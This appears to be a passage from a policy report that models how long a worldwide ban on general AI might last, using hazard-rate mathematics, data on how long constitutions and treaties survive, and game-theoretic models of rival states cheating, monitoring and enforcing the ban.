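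A successful ban would also remove some of the evidence that it was needed. Opponents of nuclear power could point to working reactors, and the Fukushima accident gave Germans a new reason to reject a technology they had argued about for decades. If nobody built general AI, it would cause no accidents that could renew support for the ban. Accidents with permitted AI tools might remind people of the danger, or might persuade them that the worst AI could do was bearable.

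A ban can survive a temporary loss of interest, since the law stays in force if the legislature does nothing. But inaction won't produce inspectors who care about the job or governments willing to pay for sanctions against a country that has started to build general AI. For that, people born after the ban began would have to want it for reasons of their own, in every country capable of building general AI. If the Chinese government had lost interest by 2070, Americans who still supported the ban would have trouble saving it.

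## How small yearly chances of failure add up

A ban that is very likely to survive any given year can still be unlikely to survive a century. Its chance of lasting that long depends on its yearly chance of failure and on whether that chance changes as the ban ages. Nobody has measured either for a ban on general AI, so the examples use invented risks to show what different assumptions imply. Records of how long constitutions and treaties last give a rough idea of which risks are realistic.

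### A constant yearly risk

Suppose a ban has the same chance *p* of failing in every year it reaches. Statisticians call *p* the hazard rate. The ban survives its first year with probability 1 − *p*, and each further year multiplies that probability by 1 − *p* again, so its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

The ban's half-life is the time by which it has a 50% chance of having failed. Setting the formula equal to one half and solving for *T* gives a half-life of ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small risks, this is roughly 70 divided by the yearly risk in percent.

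| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 693 years |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 69 years |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 34 years |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 years |

A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have about a 90% chance of lasting a decade, but it would probably fail within a century. For an even chance of lasting a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.7%. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about 0.1%, or one failure in every 950 years.

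If a ban survived its first 20 years, people would still know little about which row of the table it belonged in. Survival would be likely with a yearly risk of either 1% or 0.1%, since the chance of lasting that long is 82% in the first case and 98% in the second.

The long-run figures can also make a single year's work look more valuable than it is. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) warns against focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. If a government removed all the danger from one year of a ban with a 1% yearly risk, the ban's chance of lasting a century would rise only from 36.6% to 37.0%. To raise that chance to 90%, today's governments and their successors would have to keep the yearly risk at 0.1% for the whole century.

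### Ten states

Several states might be able to break a worldwide ban, and their risks add up too. Suppose ten states could build general AI, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaving the ban in any year. The chance that all ten stay in a given year is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, so the chance that at least one leaves is 4.9%. Over a century, any one state would have a 61% chance of keeping to the ban, but the chance that all ten would is only 0.7%. For a 90% chance that all ten stay for a century, each state's yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500.

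This result depends heavily on the assumption that states leave independently, and real governments respond to the same events. Suppose half of each state's risk came from shocks that would drive out all ten at once, such as a world war. Each state would be about as likely to leave as before, but the departures would cluster in fewer years, so the yearly chance of at least one would fall from 4.9% to 2.7%. If all the risk came from such shocks, it would fall to 0.5%.

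The bad years would be rarer but worse. If one state leaves for its own reasons, the nine others can still put pressure on it, but a shared shock may leave nobody to enforce the ban.

Governments also copy each other, which makes the first departure more damaging but no more likely. If each state has a 0.5% chance of leaving unprompted, the chance that at least one leaves is the same whether the others then follow it or decide independently.

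### If the risk rises

Critics of a permanent ban expect its yearly risk of failure to grow. If they are right, the formula for constant risk no longer works. The ban's chance of survival is then approximately *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the yearly risks and *e* is about 2.718.

Suppose the risk starts at 0.5% a year and doubles smoothly every ten years. It reaches 16% a year by year 50, *H* comes to about 2.24, and the ban's chance of lasting 50 years is about 11%. Had the risk stayed at 0.5%, the chance would have been 78%. The human death rate rises in a similar way, doubling about every ten years after the age of 35, according to *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law* (Richmond and Roehner, 2015).

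Most of the risk of failure comes late. The ban in this example still has an 80% chance of reaching its twentieth year and a 60% chance of reaching its thirtieth. If the ban had held for two decades, an observer in year 20 could easily miss that its yearly risk had already quadrupled.

### If nobody knows the risk

Nobody would know a new ban's yearly risk of failure, even if that risk were constant. This uncertainty raises the ban's forecast chance of lasting.

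In a hypothetical group of 100 bans, 50 are sturdy, with a 0.5% risk of failing each year, and 50 are fragile, with a 3.5% risk, so the average risk is 2%. After 50 years, about 39 of the sturdy bans and 8 of the fragile ones are still in force. No individual ban has become safer, but the average yearly risk among the 47 survivors has halved to about 1% because most of the fragile bans have failed.

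The same reasoning applies to a single ban that might be sturdy or fragile. Each year it survives is evidence that it is sturdy. Sozou (1998) used this idea in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* to study why people discount delayed rewards the way they do. A reward might vanish before it arrives, and if people don't know how likely that is, the hazard will appear to fall with time.

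Two types of ban are too few to be realistic. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes how Sozou instead gave the unknown risk an exponential distribution, in which low values are more likely than high ones and there is no fixed maximum. If the average risk is *m*, averaging the survival curves for every possible risk gives a chance of 1/(1 + *mT*) of lasting *T* years. With an average of 2%, the ban has a one in three chance of lasting a century, compared with about 13% for a known risk of exactly 2%. The estimated yearly risk for a ban that has survived *T* years is *m*/(1 + *mT*), which here falls from 2% at the start to 1% after 50 years.

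Uncertainty about the yearly risk hardly matters over short periods. A ban's chance of lasting ten years is 83% with the unknown risk and 82% with the known one. The difference grows later because nearly all the chance of lasting for centuries comes from the possibility that the yearly risk was very low all along.

This affects how people should extend short forecasts. Suppose an expert gives a ban a 10% chance of failing within ten years. If every decade has the same independent risk, the ban has a 35% chance of lasting a century. If the 10% is instead an average over possibilities that range from very safe to very fragile, the exponential model gives 47%. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues generally for extending forecasts with models in which the outcome of one period is evidence about the next.

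### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to go on lasting. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows that uncertainty about the size of a risk is enough to produce the effect, whether the risk is constant, as in the example of the 100 bans, or rises fairly slowly. Nothing has to grow stronger, though Nassim Taleb, who popularised the idea, connected it with things that grow stronger under stress.

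In the exponential example, a new ban has an even chance of lasting 50 years. A ban that has already lasted 50 years has an even chance of lasting 100 more, and one that has lasted 200 has an even chance of lasting another 250.

This is less encouraging for a new ban than it sounds, because a new ban has no track record. In 1969, the astrophysicist Richard Gott used little more than the Berlin Wall's age to estimate that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. For a ban adopted yesterday, the same method gives a range of hours to days. Ord points out that Gott's argument depends on knowing nothing except a thing's age, and people would know much more than that about an AI ban.

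The forecast for a young ban depends mostly on what the forecaster assumed beforehand. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for someone who initially considers every yearly failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* years without a failure, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). That gives a new ban a 50% chance of failing in its first year, which seems far too high. The exponential model gives about 2%. After 500 years without a failure, both give a yearly risk of about 0.2%.

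Ord also identifies two conditions that remove the effect in the long run. One is a minimum risk that applies to even the best ban. If wars and revolutions alone gave every ban a 0.5% chance of ending each year, no amount of survival could raise the estimated half-life much above 138 years. The other is a risk that grows exponentially, like the one that doubles every ten years. Suppose the starting level of that risk is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5% a year. The bans that survive will still tend to be those that started out safer, but their estimated risk will rise to about 5% a year by year 50.

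If falling costs raise a ban's risk of failure quickly enough, its age is a poor guide to how much longer it will last. So supporters of a ban can't answer the argument about falling costs by saying that old institutions tend to last.

### A ban that really grows stronger

A ban might also become safer with age if inspectors get better at their work, companies build their businesses around permitted tools, or a generation grows up thinking general AI is unacceptable. These changes would lower the yearly risk itself, whereas in the previous examples only the estimate of it fell.

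The difference would matter to anyone deciding how to protect a ban. Suppose the United States and China guarded a ban so closely for its first 50 years that it couldn't fail, and then relaxed. If ageing by itself had halved a risk of 2% a year, the ban would now face a risk of 1% a year. If the risk was constant but unknown, nobody would have learned anything about it from the 50 protected years, and the best estimate would still be 2% a year. Heavy protection in the early years is much more worthwhile in the first case.

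Survival records aren't always enough to tell the two apart. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of mortality, shows that when a death rate falls steeply at first and then ever more gently, in a precise sense, one can always explain the fall as selection among individuals whose own risks never change. Ord suggests examining the individual objects or running repeated experiments on one of them. Nobody could rerun a worldwide ban, but people could examine it by checking, for example, whether inspectors were catching violations sooner or whether parties that once opposed the ban had begun to defend it.

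A ban could last forever if the yearly risk of failure really fell, and fell fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 2% a year and halves every 20 years. The yearly risks then add up to only about 0.58 over all future time, so the ban has a 56% chance of never failing. A risk that falls as slowly as *m*/(1 + *mT*) doesn't fall fast enough, because its yearly risks add up without limit.

| Yearly risk | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
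|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, doubling every 10 years | 11% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Constant 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 8% |
| Constant 2% | 36% | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| Constant but unknown, averaging 2% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 2%, halving every 20 years | 62% | 57% | 56% |

The bans that start with a 0.5% yearly chance of failure are a quarter as likely to fail in their first year as those that start at 2%. Over a century, whether that chance rises or falls can matter more than where it starts.

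### How long constitutions last

National constitutions resemble an indefinite ban in some ways: most have no end date, drafters usually make them hard to change, and later leaders often have reasons to get rid of them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tracked 792 constitutional systems adopted in independent states between 1789 and 2006. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimate that half of constitutions fail by age 18 and that 19% survive to age 50.

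That works out to a yearly risk of about 3.8% up to age 18 and about 3.0% from then until 50. The risk seems to fall with age, but slowly and unevenly. Elkins and colleagues found that it peaks around ages 10 and 35, and saw little sign of constitutions becoming more stable until they were almost 50.

In a later analysis by the same three researchers, the risk changes more smoothly with age. According to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), which one of them wrote, it rises to about 2.7% a year when a constitution is 15 years old, then falls to about 2% by 50. These figures are hard to reconcile with the summary of the resulting book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, which gives a typical lifespan of 19 years. Even at a constant risk of 2.7% a year, about 59% of constitutions would last 19 years, not half. The earlier and later analyses both put the yearly risk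 at several times the level that would give a ban an even chance of lasting a century.

Even the modest decline in risk with age might come from selection. Constitutions in Western Europe typically last 32 years, and African ones about 10. In a mixed group like this, the fragile ones fail first, so the average risk among the survivors would fall even if no constitution became safer. Age could plausibly lower or raise the risk, since a constitution can gain public respect over time, but its contents can also go out of date. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

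The most striking result is that constitutions that are easy to amend have an estimated 70% chance of lasting 50 years, while those that are hard to amend have a 13% chance. These figures imply a yearly risk of failure of about 0.7% and 4%, respectively. But a constitution can last even if most of what it says is replaced. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times through formal amendments, and after years of boundary creep, a ban might likewise survive in name only.

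### How long treaties last

International agreements resemble a worldwide ban more closely than constitutions do, and American agreements seem to last longer than most constitutions. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* followed 7,966 American agreements listed in *Treaties in Force*, a State Department list, between 1982 and 2012. About 20% of them went out of force during 129,518 agreement-years, or roughly 1.2% a year. If that risk stayed constant, half of the agreements would be out of force after about 56 years.

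Nyarko estimated that a formal treaty, which needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, had a 15% chance of ending within the study's roughly 30 years, compared with 50% for an executive agreement, which doesn't need that vote. Spread evenly, these are risks of about 0.5% and 2.3% a year. The estimates are for a typical agreement in the data, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan.

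If a ban had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting a century, which is better than critics of permanent bans expect. But there are several reasons not to rely on that figure.

Nyarko's measure is generous. Koremenos (2019) notes in a response to the study that "durability" there means that an agreement stays listed in *Treaties in Force*. A treaty can stay legally in force after a member stops taking part, as New START did for three years after Russia suspended its participation. The measure can also be too harsh, because it treats an agreement that reaches its planned end date the same as one that somebody breaks.

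Governments also tend to sign agreements they expect to keep, and many agreements require little that the parties wouldn't have done anyway. A ban on general AI would require states to give up something many people expect to be enormously valuable, so its members would have more reason to leave than the parties to an ordinary agreement on taxes or extradition. All the agreements in Nyarko's data included the United States, and only 6% had more than two parties, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when ten rivals all have to stay.

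Agreements that haven't ended yet also make lifespans hard to estimate. The agreements that ended during Nyarko's study had lasted 7.3 years on average, but most of the agreements in the study were still in force when it finished. Averaging only the ones that ended would make treaties look far too fragile. Survival analysis, the method used in both the treaty and the constitution studies, corrects for this by counting the years that each remaining agreement has lasted so far. But it can't show what happens at ages that few agreements have reached, so thirty years of data on treaties can't show whether their risk of ending rises in their eightieth year.

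People who argue from famous examples make the opposite mistake. The American constitution has lasted more than two centuries, and it comes to mind because it is so unusual. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974, after 165 years.

### When one failure is final

When a constitution fails, the country usually writes another. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 between 1844 and 2006. Governments can also renegotiate most treaties that collapse. People may suffer in the meantime, but they get another chance.

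A ban's long-term prospects depend heavily on whether it can be restored after it fails. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, or about one failure every 50 years on average, and governments always restore it within two years. It would be in force about 96% of the time, which most people would consider a success. But if the first failure is permanent, the same yearly risk gives the ban only a 13% chance of lasting a century.

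A ban on general AI might fail temporarily or permanently. If a state left the ban and the others persuaded it to return before it had built anything, the failure would resemble that of an ordinary treaty. If someone built general AI, there might be no governments able to restore the ban. Even after a failed attempt, researchers would remember what they had learned, and the next attempt could start from there.

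The risk that matters most is therefore the yearly chance of a lapse multiplied by the chance that the lapse is final. If the chance of a lapse is 2% a year and governments reverse three out of four, the yearly risk of a final failure is 0.5%, and the chance of avoiding one for a century is about 61%. This assumes governments restore the ban to full strength each time. If general AI became so quick to build that nobody could stop an attempt once it had begun, every lapse would be final and the chance of avoiding one for a century would drop back to 13%.

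## Whether rivals would keep to a ban that each could gain by breaking

So far, this report has used an invented number for a state's yearly chance of leaving the ban. But leaving is a government's decision, and no higher authority can stop rival powers from making it. A ban between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists study such agreements as games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. Nobody has measured the payoffs for general AI, so these models can show what a ban's survival would depend on, but they can't predict when the ban would end.

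### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two rival powers have agreed not to build general AI, and in each period each chooses whether to keep the ban or secretly break it. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both break it and race, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0.

A government does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. Cheating earns 5 instead of 3 if the rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by complying. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it underlies the pessimistic view that a ban might not survive its first year.

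Rivals who expect to go on dealing with each other can do better. Suppose each keeps the ban until it discovers cheating and then races forever. Let a point next period be worth δ points to a government now. Keeping the ban is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the ban is at least as good as breaking it if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ must be at least 0.5. In general, δ must be at least (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff from cheating, *C* the payoff from mutual restraint and *P* the payoff from a race.

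Most governments would pass this test easily if they could catch a cheat quickly. Each period in the test is the time a cheat has before its rival responds. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year has a δ of 0.95 if that time is one year. If it were ten years, the same government's δ would be about 0.6, and it would only just pass.

### When cheating could win outright

The calculation assumes that a cheat's rival can always respond, but general AI might let the cheat win permanently. Suppose this happens with probability *q*, and the winner gets *w* in every later period. Otherwise the rival finds out in time and the two race. From the second period on, the cheat's expected payoff is *qw* + (1 − *q*)*P* per period.

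A cheat gains in the first period, so restraint can be the better choice only if the cheat expects less than *C* in each later period. If *w* is 6, the cheat expects 1 + 5*q* per period, which reaches *C*, here 3, when *q* is 0.4. At that value of *q* or higher, cheating is the better choice however much a government cares about the future. Restraint is still possible at lower values, but δ has to be at least 0.67 when *q* is 0.2 and at least 0.8 when *q* is 0.3.

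However, the winner might lose control of what it built. If it faces a 50% chance of a catastrophe with a payoff of 0, *w* falls from 6 to 3. The cheat's expected payoff is then 1 + 2*q*, which is below 3 unless the cheat is certain to win. A smaller risk of catastrophe would deter cheating less.

| Winner's chance of catastrophe | *w* | Cheating always pays once *q* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.40 |
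| 10% | 5.4 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 |

A government acts on its own estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is wrong. If *q* were 0.5, a patient government that expected a 50% chance of catastrophe would keep the ban, and one that expected 10% would break it. The agreement therefore depends on both governments believing in the danger. A lower estimate would be enough if they considered extinction much worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe were worth −6 instead of 0, a 25% chance would bring *w* down to 3.

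The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but argues that no rational government interested in its own survival could choose to pause. Cooperation in repeated games depends on the players expecting the game to continue, but the first player to pass some level of AI capability might end the game by getting so far ahead that the others gave up.

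The essay claims that cooperation therefore needs a positive chance of the game lasting forever, which is too strong. A game with a 1% chance of ending at random each year is certain to end eventually, but that only lowers a δ of 0.95 to about 0.94. The author allows for random endings in a footnote, but adds that the ending in question is different because a player would choose it and profit from it. That is a good objection, and it describes what happens when *w* is 6 and *q* is 0.4 or more, but it doesn't show that every government faces those numbers.

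The author's other main argument is that nobody can estimate *q*, because secret work on superintelligence could look just like permitted research until it succeeded. The author therefore recommends minimax regret, or choosing the action that at worst leaves the government least far short of the best result it could have had. In the author's view, a government that pauses risks permanent subordination, while one that cheats risks only sanctions or military strikes.

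A commenter objected that the AI itself might win, so that whoever broke the ban would lose too. The author conceded that breaking the ban would then be a gamble, but thought this made verification no easier, since a rival could claim to be using its chips for safety research.

Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, can favour pausing once extinction is a possible outcome. Suppose winning is worth 6, the status quo 3 and subordination 0. The worst regret from pausing is 6, when the rival cheats and wins. If a government cheats while its rival holds back, then loses control of the AI, its regret is 3 minus the value of extinction. Cheating therefore has a worst regret of 3 for a government that considers extinction no worse than subordination, which makes cheating the better choice under this rule. If the government values extinction at −6, the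 worst regret from cheating rises to 9, and pausing is better.

### When cheating isn't tempting

If governments fear general AI enough, they may not want to build it first even when they could get away with it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, makes this point in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise gets a world order that favours it. If its competitor builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the surviving order favours the competitor. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the order is somewhere in between. A country that expects its competitor to rush should rush too, since that gives it a lower chance of extinction and a more favourable world order. But if the competitor is holding back,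 rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

Whether rushing is worth it depends on how much the country wants to dominate. Suppose it values extinction at 0 and its own preferred order at 1. Rushing is then worth 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value it places on the shared order. The country should therefore hold back if it considers the shared order more than about 56% as good as its own.

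Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, it has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back from building general AI and one where both rush to build it. Which one they reach can depend on what each expects the other to do, so Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will defect may cause it to do so.

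He also says the argument fails when a government doesn't believe in the danger. Such a government may rush whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement in which everybody slows down. For example, a government that put the risk of extinction at 5% from rushing and zero from waiting would hold back only if it thought the shared order at least 95% as good as its own.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same kind of game, which they call a "trust dilemma", to argue against a US race for superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on these assumptions, rivals might attack the project before it was finished. They add that an AI able to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped control,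 and that if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy.

In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above about 11%. This is why they think even very imperfect verification could work.

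The conclusion depends on the chosen payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice in a single round.

Another of their examples shows how suspicion could still start a race. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If inspections lowered the 20% to less than 10%, it would hold back. But if the United States put its own chance of losing control at 1%, it would hold back only if it were more than 99% sure that China was doing the same.

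Making AI safer would also make breaking a ban more tempting. This is a serious problem for an indefinite ban, because its supporters want researchers to use the time to make AI safer. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* noted that the usual temptation to defect would return as people came closer to being able to build AI safely. In the repeated game, cutting the winner's risk from 50% to 10% raises the winner's expected payoff, *w*, from 3 to 5.4. A conditional ban is supposed to end at about that point, but a permanent one would have to last through years in which general AI looked both valuable and reasonably safe.

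### Punishments that governments would carry out

In the repeated game, the threat to race forever after a single violation keeps both sides honest, but it may not be believable. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that no third party can enforce, and he developed a theory of them in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). He points out that diplomats can always meet again after one side cheats. Both sides would rather go back to 3 points each than race for 1, so they have a reason to forgive. A government that foresees this has less to fear if it cheats.

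A punishment is believable only if the injured side would rather carry it out than waive it. Barrett uses a strategy called Getting-Even, in which the cheat has to keep the agreement while the other side breaks it for as long as the cheat did. With the payoffs above, the cheat gets 5 and then 0, compared with a total of 6 for keeping the agreement in both periods. The injured side gets 5 while it punishes, rather than the 3 it would get by forgiving at once. The required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

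If Getting-Even were applied literally to general AI, the injured side would work on the banned technology for a while, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. A ban would need a penalty that benefits the enforcers in some other way, perhaps by making the violator hand over chips or pay compensation.

Barrett finds that two countries can always sustain full cooperation in his model if they are patient enough. Larger groups find it harder, because all the others have to stop cooperating with each other to punish one cheat. Depending on the payoffs, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation can be two, four or 150 countries. This limit tends to be high when the total gain from cooperation is small, so cooperation is hardest to sustain where it would do the most good.

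Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett explains that the benefit was so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty only had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and it restricted trade with non-members to help do both. A ban on general AI would be similar if each government thought that building general AI would be a mistake even if no other government held back. Montreal would be a poor guide if governments saw general AI mainly as a prize.

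Barrett's limits on how many countries will cooperate don't apply directly to AI. In his model, each country that cooperates adds a fixed amount to everyone's benefit, whereas one state that built general AI could undo the restraint of all the others. The problem of forgiveness still applies, because governments will be less afraid to break a ban if they expect to restore it easily afterwards.

### Why rivals refuse inspectors

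Better monitoring would help in all of these games, yet rivals rarely agree to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the result that two rivals could always find an acceptable deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would get no more of a head start than it would have had without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race as long as neither cheated.

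Real inspections also reveal other secrets. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons learns how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never convinced the rest of the world that the programmes were over, and the United States invaded in 2003.

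Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they might have revealed how weak it was, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings accounted for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They picked the settings for variety, so the figure shows that the problem affected some very large arms races, but not how many arms races it caused.

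Their theory suggests that a ban on general AI would be harder to monitor than most arms agreements. A limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because cheating changes the balance of power more when nobody is supposed to have any. Capabilities that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian ones also need more intrusive inspections. Inspecting research on algorithms would be especially sensitive, because that research often takes place beside commercial or military secrets.

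Katzke and Futerman think arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, because civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence. They expect a project to build it to look different from ordinary AI work, and no economy would depend on a system that nobody had built yet. States could also protect their secrets by keeping the largest training centres separate from the computers that run military AI.

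A ban on general AI falls between those two cases, because permitted tools would use the same chips and many of the same methods. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence on scattered computers or with much less computing power. Chips that could reveal whether a country was complying, and nothing else, would ease the tension between transparency and security.

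### A response window that shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan combined a game of this kind with a model of AI progress to study how long an agreement could remain worthwhile. In the game, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop work on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own work before the follower catches up.

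From the start of the pause, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower has to finish with its own, much slower research.

Gan calculates the payoffs from assumed values. For each country, survival is worth 1, and sole control of the resulting AI is worth another 4. The two countries split that 4 equally unless only one advances, in which case it gets all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. After subtracting costs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

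A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival discovers the breakout in time. Complying gets it 2.5, so cheating is no better on average if the chance of discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Gan measures monitoring by the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme while it was running. For the chance of discovery within the response window to reach 32%, the monthly rate must be at least 0.383 divided by the length of the window in months.

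The two countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 times the monthly rate of discovery. They would therefore refuse any rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. This maximum equals the minimum rate needed to deter cheating when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterring cheating would take more monitoring than the countries would accept.

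Even if both countries comply fully, the time a secret programme would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped keeps shrinking. Gan assumes that the supply of computing power goes on doubling every six months, so a programme that starts later has more chips.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed | Value after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
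| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 18 the agreement is still worth slightly more than a race, which is worth 1.0. That advantage disappears at month 18.9, even though the follower is no closer to the leader in ability than on the first day.

This date moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement pays |
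|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the limit at month 31.8 would come only from the planned end of the pause, because a country that started cheating later could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Matching safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. If the leader could expect 55% of control after a race, the follower would gain less from the agreement and be more tempted to break it.

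When rivals are more evenly matched, the follower catches up sooner. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement would therefore never be worthwhile at the original cost of monitoring, though it could start if monitoring cost half as much.

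If the two countries were equal in ability as well, either could take the lead as soon as it cheated. Whether an agreement was worthwhile would then depend on how big a lead a country needed to win. If a secret programme had to make as much progress as a full-speed one makes in its first 12 months, the agreement would be worthwhile until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress were enough, it would never be worthwhile. This matters for the United States and China, whose leading companies may be only about six months apart.

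### How far to trust these dates

Monitoring that is enough to deter a country from cheating may not be enough to stop one that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's example, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. That might be tolerable if all governments were as calculating as the model assumes, but a permanent ban has to survive reckless ones too. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and would cost each country roughly three and a half times what it gains from the agreement.

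A higher risk of catastrophe can also make cheating harder to deter, an effect that is less obvious from the simpler games. Gan's payoffs use lower chances of catastrophe than the AI Futures Project scenario from which he took his timings. When he uses that scenario's risks, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research the threat becomes believable, and the agreement is worthwhile from then until month 10.4.

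If the risk is much lower, with a race ending in catastrophe 28% of the time, the threat deters rivals from breaking the ban from the first day. But the agreement is then so little better than a race that it stops being worthwhile almost immediately.

In Gan's game, however, a government can respond to a breakout only by resuming its own programme. A government that could instead cut off the cheat's chip supply or disable its data centres wouldn't have to join a race it feared. A ban backed by such threats might hold even when the danger was extreme.

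Gan says that he chose the payoffs for illustration and that the dates aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. In his model, being overtaken even temporarily also counts as a decisive loss. Yet in his simulation, a leader that ignores a breakout and restarts on schedule at month 36 still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. If arriving first were all that mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

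The model also covers only one round of decisions, although a long ban would involve many. Governments that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating, which could make it last longer. False alarms and findings that one side kept secret could shorten it. Even when the agreement would benefit both countries, a race remains a stable outcome, because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

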